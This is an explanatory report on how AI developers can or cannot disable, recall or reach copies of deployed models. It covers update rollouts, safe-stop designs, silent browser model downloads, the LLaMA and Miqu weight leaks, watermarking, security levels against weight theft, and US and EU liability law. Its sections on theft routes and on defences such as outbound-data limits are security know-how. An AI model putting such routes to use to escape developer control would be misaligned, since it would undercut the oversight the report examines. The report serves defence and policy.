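The weak point is the assumption that all devices behave alike. Most phones are online nearly all the time, but an old tablet may be offline for months. Suppose 80% of devices take half a day on average to reconnect, 10% take 41 days and 10% never do. It is still true that 90% reconnect and that they take five days on average, but the results in the second row of the table are very different.

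| Devices | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike, 90% reconnect, average wait 5 days | 16% | 68% | 90% |
| Mixed, same share and same average wait | 69% | 82% | 85% |
| Formula fitted to the uptake of iOS 18 | 1% | 7% | 27% |

For a mixed population of devices, the simple formula underestimates how far an update will spread in the first day and overestimates how far it will spread in the first month. A developer that kept records of how quickly earlier updates spread would get better estimates from those.

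The last row shows what can happen when the owner has to accept an update as well as reconnect. Apple released iOS 18 in September 2024 and reported it on 68% of iPhones in late January 2025 and 82% in early June. The formula matches both figures if *s* is 85% and τ is 79 days, but two measurements are too few to test it, and the early values in the table are extrapolations. Many people put off a major new system because they don't want their phone to change, so an urgent fix would probably spread faster. Still, an on-device model that changes only with the operating system could take months to replace.

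Product recalls reach a smaller share of items when they depend on the owner to act. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that companies had dealt with about two-thirds of recalled items overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. Most of the items dealt with were pulled from shops and warehouses. Car recalls reach more owners because makers can trace them through registration records, but they still commonly leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired.

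Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 after its batteries began catching fire in 2016, and by December American customers had returned over 93% of the recalled phones. They had strong reasons to return them because Samsung was offering refunds and airlines had banned the phone. A user whose phone has a faulty summarising tool would feel much less urgency.

Samsung prepared an update that would stop the phones still in use from charging. Verizon, a US mobile network, at first refused to send it to its customers because some of them had no other phone to call for help over the holidays, but it sent the update in January. Samsung had the technical means to disable the phones, but it needed Verizon's agreement to do so for Verizon's customers.

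### Machines that cannot simply stop

Verizon's objection applies much more strongly to machines that move. Disabling the model that steers a car at motorway speed may make the car more dangerous over the next ten seconds than it was with a faulty model. Engineers therefore give such machines a safe state, which the machine should enter when something fails. For a driverless car, this is a stable, stopped position, preferably out of traffic.

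The safe state has to suit the surroundings. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misread the situation, though pulling over is normally sensible for a stopped car.

A remote stop for a car should therefore usually tell it to finish the trip, park and not start again. If most of the cars in a fleet park every night, most will have stopped within about a day. The software should likewise check leases only before a journey begins. The developer might still want an immediate stop if the model had begun to miss pedestrians, since finishing the trip could then injure someone.

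Factory robots have three standard ways of stopping. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. Cutting the power could make a robot arm without brakes drop a heavy part, or make a walking robot fall on someone. A drone needs enough control left to land.

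In all these machines, something other than the disabled model has to carry out the stop. This could be a simpler controller that can brake and keep to a lane but cannot plan a journey. The developer has to build and test that controller before delivery. A robot company that uses one large model for everything may have no safe way to turn the model off while the robot is moving.

### Disputes over silent installation

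The background channel that makes it possible to stop a model has also angered people by delivering models they never asked for. In April 2026 Hanff created a new Chrome profile for an automated test of websites, and nobody typed or clicked anything in it. The next day, according to the Mac's log of file changes, Chrome wrote the 4 GB model to the disk in under 15 minutes. Google's documentation may explain this. If Chrome's scam detection is active in a new profile, a website can sometimes start the download just by checking whether the model is available.

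Hanff also complained that Chrome downloads the file again when users delete it. A user had raised this with Google the previous October, reporting that the folder came back after they turned off all the related settings and deleted it (vvanglro hulk, 2025, *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*). A Google engineer answered that users could not prevent this. In March 2026, another user learned that nobody could stop a download once it had begun (Mummery, 2026, *What's the best way to prematurely terminate a model download*).

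Organisations had more control, because their administrators could block the download with a policy. By May 2025, STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), a copy of a US government security checklist, included a check that they had done so.

In reply to Hanff's complaint, Google said that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud. It also said that in February it had begun rolling out a setting to turn the model off and remove it. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) found the setting on a Windows computer but not on a Mac with the same version of Chrome, and heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* did not find it. Where the setting exists, turning it off deletes the model's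 files and stops the features that need them, according to *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*.

Hanff believes the download is illegal in the European Union. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get a user's consent before storing information on their device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. He argues that Chrome works without the model and that nobody requested it. Google could answer that scam detection is part of a modern browser and protects people best when it is already installed. That is a good reason to offer the feature, but it is harder to argue that users explicitly requested it. Telepolis.pl's *Chrome pod ostrzałem. Cichaczem ściąga gigabajty danych* points out that Hanff's view is one researcher's opinion, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

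In October 2026, Hanff (2026) also alleged that about 30 of 100 leading English-language websites were using Chrome's AI interface without the consent that EU law requires, either for Google's advertising or for fingerprinting (recognising a device by its particular combination of features). He does not explain in his short post how he established this, so the claim needs independent checking.

The same article could complicate a removal because it also covers gaining access to information already on a device, which might include checking whether a faulty model is there. The exception depends on what the user requested, not on how dangerous the model is. A developer would face less legal risk if it had told users at installation that it might later disable or delete the model, and why. If users had paid for the feature, the developer should expect to refund some of them.

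People who object to silent downloads may also block the developer's later corrections. According to Microsoft's documentation, turning off the browser's component updates stops the model from downloading. A company that did this after the model had arrived might keep the old version and never receive the replacement.

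## Leaked and stolen weights

People who use a model on a phone or a company server normally have permission. Someone who has stolen the weights, or downloaded them after a leak, has no contract with the developer and no reason to install its updates. A lease can't stop such a copy from running either, unless the weights were encrypted when they were stolen or leaked.

### LLaMA and Miqu

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. Meta approved requests case by case, according to CyberScoop. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Futurism's *Loose Lips* infers that the leaker was most likely someone with early access.

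Users soon put the model on Hugging Face and GitHub. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one user's repository went offline. But the link on 4chan was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no single company could delete the file. CyberScoop found several torrents offering it.

The second leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, according to Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*. A link to the files appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests by users. According to VentureBeat, some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models without announcement.

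Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation on 31 January with a post blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access (reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). He described Miqu as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and "distributed quite openly". He played down the leak, but he could not recall the copies that people had downloaded in the previous three days.

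*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two", citing coverage of LLaMA and Miqu. The doubtful case is presumably Miqu, which was already old when it leaked. Neither leak seems to have required hacking, because each developer had already given the weights to people outside the company.

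### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft or leak of a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026, but that is only weak evidence that none happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The incidents that did come to light involved things other than model weights. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*. A recorder is poorly suited to stealing a terabyte of weights, but it could capture conversations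 about how OpenAI trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to reveal such know-how.

That spring, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had taken the weights.

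### Confirming and tracing a copy

A developer that hears of a leak should first check that the file is genuine. If nobody has altered it, its hash (a short code calculated from the whole file) will match the original's. A compressed copy like Miqu has a different hash, so the developer has to compare its weights or outputs with the original's. The developer needs no special legal power to examine a file that anyone can download, but may need a court order to inspect one on a private server. The drawback of announcing that the file is genuine is that it tells everyone who was unsure that the file is worth having.

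To find the source of a leak, the developer can check its own download records and use any audit rights in its contracts. In the United States, a copyright owner can also obtain a subpoena that requires a hosting site to identify an uploader. These subpoenas are much less useful against people sharing a torrent, because appeals courts have held that they do not apply to internet providers that merely carry the traffic.

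The file itself may also contain evidence. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to identify models, divides model fingerprints into three groups:

| What the investigator compares | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The weights | The file itself |
| The model's internal calculations as it processes text | Usually the file, or partial access to the running model |
| Answers to specially chosen prompts | Only the ability to ask questions |

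Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence that one model was derived from another. One recent method lines up matching blocks of weights in the two models and measures how similar they are. According to the survey, its developers report that it can still tell related models from unrelated ones after large amounts of further training. It works well on a leaked file that anyone can download, but not on a model that a thief offers only through a website.

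These fingerprints identify the model but not the customer who leaked it, because every customer may have the same weights. To distinguish between customers, the developer has to mark each copy differently before delivery, for instance by slightly changing certain weights in a secret pattern. A 10-bit mark can distinguish 1,024 customers, but a longer one makes false matches less likely. If an unrelated model would yield random bits, the chance of those bits matching any of 1,000 customers' 40-bit marks is about one in a billion. Compression and further training may damage some bits, so a practical mark has to be longer or include repeated bits.

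A developer can also train a model to memorise certain text and later check whether a suspect model finds that text unusually predictable. *EverTracer* (2025) uses this approach and reports that the fingerprint was robust in experiments that included removing some of the model's weights and merging it with another model. The test requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each piece of text, which a thief's website might not reveal. The paper notes that researchers have not systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase the memorised text. A developer could presumably give each customer's copy different text to memorise, but two customers who compared their copies might then find and remove the marks.

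Even a perfect watermark shows only whose copy leaked. A hacker may have stolen it from the customer, or someone at the developer may have taken it before delivery. Mensch said Miqu was watermarked but did not explain whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. Watermarking may persuade customers to guard their copies better, but after a leak it helps only with attribution.

### Takedowns and the law

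Meta's takedown notice, quoted by Vice, described the posting of LLaMA as "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice keeps its protection from lawsuits over that material. Hosts therefore tend to remove material without first deciding whether it infringes. An uploader who objects can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the file within about two weeks unless the developer sues.

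A lawsuit would raise the question of whether anyone owns copyright in weights. American copyright requires a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone is not enough. A developer could argue that its engineers chose the training data, architecture and settings, and that courts protect compiled programs, which a machine also produces. But a compiled program is a translation of code that somebody wrote, and nobody wrote or chose the individual numbers in a model, so the argument looks uncertain at best. Mistral would have had an even harder case over Miqu, because it had built the model on Meta's weights.

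Trade secret law fits weights better than copyright does because it does not require an author. In the United States, the developer has to show that the weights are valuable because they are secret and that it took reasonable steps to protect them. It can then sue the leaker and anyone who obtained the file knowing, or having good reason to know, that it came from theft or a breach of confidence. In extraordinary cases, a federal court can order officers to seize a stolen copy without warning the holder.

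But trade secret protection weakens as a leak spreads, because information that is generally known is no longer secret. The leaker remains liable, but the developer would have a much harder case against someone who downloads the file a year later. Careless handling can also defeat the claim. Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed Miqu "quite openly" would have been awkward in a trade secret case. The takedown rules also don't cover trade secrets, so a host that doubts the copyright claim may wait for a court order, unless its own terms forbid the upload.

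Prosecutors can bring trade secret cases too. In August 2026 a California judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The threat of prison may deter an employee from taking weights, but it does much less to deter a foreign intelligence service, and a conviction does not recover copies already in circulation.

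### Cutting off users and warning authorities

If the developer learns who is running a leaked model, it can ask their cloud provider to close their account. The provider's terms commonly prohibit unlawful use and usually give it the right to do this, but the developer has no such right and may have to ask a court for an injunction. A request to the provider is most likely to succeed against someone who openly sells access to the model, because their website is evidence. To find every private copy on its machines, a provider would have to search its customers' data, and many customers use encryption to prevent that.

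Someone running leaked weights can also move to another provider or buy hardware. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief does not need a large budget. If someone runs a small leaked model at home, no provider can stop them by closing an account.

A developer should warn the authorities much earlier if the model is dangerous. If a stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, security agencies can tell hospitals and power companies to fix their systems before the thief attacks them. The warning may help even if nobody ever finds the copy. A company needs no special legal authority to report a crime, and OpenAI referred the conference-room case to the FBI. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of policy proposals, classes the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety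 incident".

### Security levels

A developer has so little control over a leaked copy that it has to rely mainly on preventing leaks. RAND interviewed about thirty experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It also defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
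|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
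| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply on the top two. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

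Limiting the rate of outgoing data can slow theft because model weights are large files. If the hardware allows only ten megabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes about nine days to transfer instead of a couple of hours, which gives the security team longer to notice. Some experts considered this defence extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

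Developers' public statements suggest protection around the middle of RAND's scale. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards describes measures against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own safety scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete most of a list of further security improvements by July 2027.

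The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. Anthropic seems to think the industry needs more, since its recommendations for all developers name SL4, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic has also tested how much working on isolated networks would reduce productivity, although in May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years.

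### The risk from each added holder

A developer's own security does not protect the copies it gives to others. RAND warns that a thief can bypass a secure system by finding a less secure copy. If a developer at SL3 delivers readable weights to a bank at SL1, an amateur may be able to steal the model from the bank.

The risk of a leak or theft also grows with the number of holders. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of having its copy leaked or stolen in a given year, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses an invented value of 1% for *p*.

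| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 91.9% |

In practice the holders' risks may be linked, for instance if they all run serving software with the same flaw. With ten holders, the yearly chance of at least one leak would then be between 1% and 9.6%, depending on how closely the risks are linked. This should give the developer little reassurance, since a single leak can spread the weights across torrent sites.

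Holders also differ in how well they protect their copies. Suppose nine holders each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak and a tenth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5.9%, but it would be about 0.9% without the tenth holder. To reduce the risk, a developer should therefore start with its least secure holder, either by helping it improve its security or by running the model for it on the developer's own machines.

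## Who is legally responsible for a copy the developer cannot reach

A developer may have to pay for damage caused by a copy of its model even if it cannot stop the copy. Whether it must pay depends on the country, who holds the copy, and the legal definition of "control". Courts have decided few cases about AI models, so lawyers mostly rely on new statutes and on rules written for other products.

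### Shutdown in American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, any such model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives, including unmodified copies, that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

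The limit to controlled models was partly a late addition. The June 2024 draft applied this limit only to derivatives, so the draft could have covered an original model wherever it was running. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of that draft, nevertheless assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", and the final text matched that assurance.

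The bill never defined control, so it was unclear whether Anthropic controlled the copies of Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic could have argued that it did not, because it has no access to the accounts where AWS runs them. The bill also required operators of huge computing clusters to be able to shut down models "under the customer's control", but AWS runs these copies itself. Read literally, neither the developer's duty nor the operator's clearly covered them. A court might have decided that Anthropic controls a copy if it can tell AWS to remove it.

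Some of the bill's other duties, such as reporting safety incidents, also covered only derivatives the developer controlled. But its rules on release applied regardless of control. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required it to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause such harm, whoever held them. A developer that published its weights would not have needed a way to get them back, but it would have been responsible for the decision to publish. The bill also voided contract clauses that would have passed this liability on to customers.

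Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting mainly that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Its successor, SB 53, was much milder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records an agreed amendment that would have required large developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model, but not to have that ability. The disclosure requirement applied only to developers that kept control of a model, because the committee considered it impossible to shut down open-weight models completely.

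The law California enacted in September 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), omits even that disclosure. The legislature also narrowed the duty to report stolen weights. In July's version, any theft of a covered model's weights was a "critical safety incident", but under the final law a theft qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury.

New York and Illinois followed California with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois row below relies on an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final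 passage.

| Law | Must the developer be able to shut the model down? | When must it report stolen weights? | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if it controls the model | If the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | No | If the theft results in death or injury | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No | If the theft results in death or injury | 72 hours |
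| Illinois Act | No | If the theft results in death or injury | 72 hours |

New York seems to have weakened its reporting rule in the same way. A National Law Review summary, apparently of the rule before it was amended, lists the theft or escape of weights as reportable without requiring that anyone be hurt.

If a criminal group steals the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into hospital networks, the developer probably need not report the theft under the three enacted laws until a patient is hurt. Each law requires a warning within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft that has not yet hurt anyone may not count as a critical safety incident. A sensible developer would warn the authorities anyway. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act may consider adding reporting requirements.

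These laws can still make a voluntary promise binding. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. If the framework promises that the developer can shut down every copy in partners' clouds within six hours, and it can't, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The risk of a penalty also gives cautious developers a reason to leave the promise out.

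None of the three enacted laws decides who compensates a victim. The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right to sue. All three laws leave other laws in place, and New York's also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. Victims therefore have to rely on ordinary liability law. A bill introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would limit that route too, by shielding developers that publish certain safety documents from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

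### Recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities more direct powers to have a product removed. It distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as Claude, from an AI system, the finished product that people use. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants.

Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so this duty is not yet in force.

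The Act defines withdrawal as any measure aimed at keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure aimed at getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider could therefore recall software by disabling it, without getting the copy back.

The word "aimed" in the definition suggests that the law requires a serious attempt at a recall rather than a guaranteed result, which matters when people have already copied the file. If a hospital runs the system on its own servers, the provider could recall it by sending a shutdown command, or by telling the hospital to stop using it and asking for written confirmation. If thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, the provider can take down the official listing, warn the users it knows about and stop supplying updates. These measures aim at a recall even though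 most copies will survive them, but no court has settled how much effort is enough.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the duty to recall can pass to another company. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a recruitment agency turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants, the agency takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must still cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

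Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system also has a duty to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. A bank that received a detailed safety warning from the developer would struggle to claim that it had no such reason.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that cannot recall published weights could argue that its failure was neither intentional nor negligent, though the Commission might answer that publishing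 them was negligent.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. But if an army lends its system to a civilian ambulance service, the Act can apply to that use. The exclusion also refers to systems, not models, so a developer that sells one model to both banks and an army probably keeps its general duties for the model.

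### Control under Europe's product liability rules

The AI Act lets authorities order companies to act but barely covers compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets injured people claim it. The Directive applies to products, expressly including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

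Only individuals can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the loss of data they do not use for work at all. A patient injured because of a faulty diagnostic model could sue, but a bank that lost money because its model made bad trades could not. The manufacturer cannot use a contract with the hospital to avoid liability to the patient.

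Under the traditional European rule, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence for certain defects within the "manufacturer's control", including those due to software or to the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer has control if it changes the product, agrees to someone else changing it, or can supply updates itself or through a third party.

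This kind of control is much broader than the ability to stop a copy. Cohere may have control in the Directive's sense if it can offer a safer version to a customer that runs its model on a disconnected network, even though it could not shut down the old version. Under the Directive's explanatory recitals, however, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update when the owner fails to install one it was offered.

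A lease is harder to classify. If the serving software renews it over the internet, the same connection can probably deliver updates, and the developer has control. If somebody carries the renewals in by hand, the developer can withhold them but may have no practical way to update the software. A court would then have to decide whether the power to stop a product counts as control when the definition refers to the power to update or change it.

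Keeping a connection to a model can therefore prolong the developer's liability. Suppose two companies each sell a model to a hospital, and three years later researchers find a way to make such models reveal patients' records. One company has kept the ability to send updates, so the hospital's patients can argue that it should have sent a fix. The other handed over its weights and ended all support, so it can argue that the product left its control on delivery.

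A developer would gain less from cutting the connection than this example suggests, because a model's weights don't change after delivery. If a model misreads a certain kind of scan in its third year, it would also have misread that scan on the first day. The defect existed when the product went on sale, so the developer cannot avoid liability for it by disconnecting afterwards.

The connection matters more to a separate defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the Directive, that includes knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product. If researchers first work out how to find the scan problem two years after delivery, a developer still supplying updates loses this defence from then on, while one that gave up control on the first day may keep it. Some EU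 countries may exclude the defence, which would give developers less reason to cut the connection.

### Liability under American law

American product liability law varies by state, but liability generally depends on whether the product was defective when the manufacturer sold it. Courts are still deciding whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. If a state does not treat software as a product, the victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

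Many states also require a manufacturer to warn customers about a serious danger it discovers after the sale. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits this duty to cases where a reasonable seller would give a warning. That depends on how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and whether they can act on it. A developer with ten corporate customers could warn each of them directly. Meta could not have individually warned everyone who downloaded LLaMA from a torrent, although it could have published a notice.

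A duty to recall is much rarer. Under the Restatement, a seller must recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires it, or if the seller has voluntarily begun a recall. In both cases, the seller must carry out the recall with reasonable care. A developer that does nothing after a warning may therefore face fewer claims than one that tries to disable dangerous copies but does it badly. The rule could discourage developers from starting a recall, but it makes sense because customers may stop taking their own precautions once they believe the developer is dealing with the problem.

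Companies can shift the cost of liability through an indemnity, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. If a hospital insists on running a model without a shutdown mechanism, the developer might ask it to pay for any claims that result. An injured patient can still sue the developer, which then has to recover the money from the hospital and bears the loss if the hospital goes bankrupt.

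Military suppliers have an extra defence. David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, drowned when his aircraft crashed off Virginia and he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

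1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment matched them, and
3. the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

An AI developer would probably have most trouble with the specifications. Nobody at the Department of War chose Claude Gov's billions of parameters, and testing a finished model is not the same as specifying its design. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders standard helicopters by model number. The government then has no particular interest in how the hatch opens, so the defence does not apply. An ordinary commercial model delivered to an army seems similar. A developer would have a better chance with a model trained to detailed military requirements for refusals and accuracy, at least for defects in the features those requirements covered.

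### Four copies that keep running

Suppose a developer learns that its model helps users break into medical devices, and asks its cloud partner to remove the model. The partner takes three days because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. On the second day, someone uses the model to disable an insulin pump, and the patient is injured. Under the EU Directive, a developer can have control through a third party, so the patient could probably sue the developer if the model was defective, and the developer could then try to recover the money from the partner. In the United States, the patient could sue both for negligence, and in many states a jury would divide the blame between them. The partner's defense would be weak because it knew about the danger and could have stopped the model.

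A company with the model on its own servers may also ignore a request to stop using it, and the reason the developer gave then matters a great deal. If the developer ended an insurer's licence over an unpaid invoice, the insurer is in breach of contract but has not been warned that the model is unsafe. If the developer explained that the model gives dangerous advice about drug doses and the insurer kept using it to advise patients, an American court might hold the insurer mainly or even solely responsible. Under the EU Directive, the insurer's conduct would not reduce what the developer owes an injured patient for a defective product, although the developer could seek repayment from the insurer. A developer should therefore describe the danger in writing even when the contract lets it end the licence without giving a reason.

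When the user is a military, the victim may have nobody to sue. In the earlier example of a model that mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles, suppose a commander ignores the developer's warning and hits an ambulance abroad. The AI Act does not cover a purely military system, and California and New York exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The US government is immune from most lawsuits over combat in wartime or injuries in foreign countries, and its soldiers generally cannot sue it for injuries related to their service. The developer may be able to use the *Boyle* defence, and its warning would help it meet the third condition.

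If that developer had a working off switch, the victim's family could ask why the developer had not used it. A supplier to the military therefore has both a legal and a commercial reason to avoid having a switch. Anthropic's undisputed evidence that it cannot shut down Claude on the department's networks would help it against such a claim, because a court is unlikely to blame it for not doing something it could not do.

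A thief is responsible for the damage he does with a stolen model, but the victim may never find him, and he may have no money, so the victim will probably seek compensation from whoever failed to guard the weights. American courts have long disagreed about a similar case, in which a driver leaves the keys in an unlocked car and a thief runs someone over. Some hold the driver liable because the theft and the accident were foreseeable, while others hold only the thief liable. A developer that left the weights of a dangerous model on a poorly protected server would be in a worse legal position than the driver, because the harm could be much greater and the developer would know it.

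If the thief took the weights from a bank, the bank's security would also be at issue. The developer might still share the blame if it delivered a dangerous model to a customer it knew was careless. California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, but it is unclear whether weights a bank holds under licence count as unreleased. The EU Directive gives a defence to a developer that never put the model on the market, so if someone stole an unreleased model, a victim would have to rely on national negligence law.

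### Three ways to divide responsibility

Lawmakers could assign each duty to whoever has the control needed to carry it out, as SB 1047 did for shutdown, so that the law never requires the impossible. A university that publishes a small model would not have to track down every downloaded copy, and a company that runs the machine hosting a model would know that it has to be able to switch the model off. But a developer could reduce its duties by giving up control.

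Another approach would hold developers legally responsible for the decision to put a copy beyond their reach. An invented example shows how much this could change their behaviour. Suppose a copy at a customer's site has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident after the developer has discovered the danger. The expected damage is $500,000 a year. A lease costing $100,000 a year would prevent four-fifths of these accidents, reducing the expected damage to $100,000 a year. Assume whoever has control pays for the remaining accidents.

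| | Yearly cost without a lease | Yearly cost with a lease |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer, if duty follows control | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer, if it answers for delivery beyond its reach | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The lease saves $300,000 a year overall, but a developer responsible only for copies it controls would lose $200,000 by providing it. If the developer is also responsible for copies it cannot stop, including the lease saves it money. This result depends on the lease being cheap and effective. No lease works on a stolen copy, so in that case the same rule would instead encourage the developer to spend more on security or deliver fewer copies.

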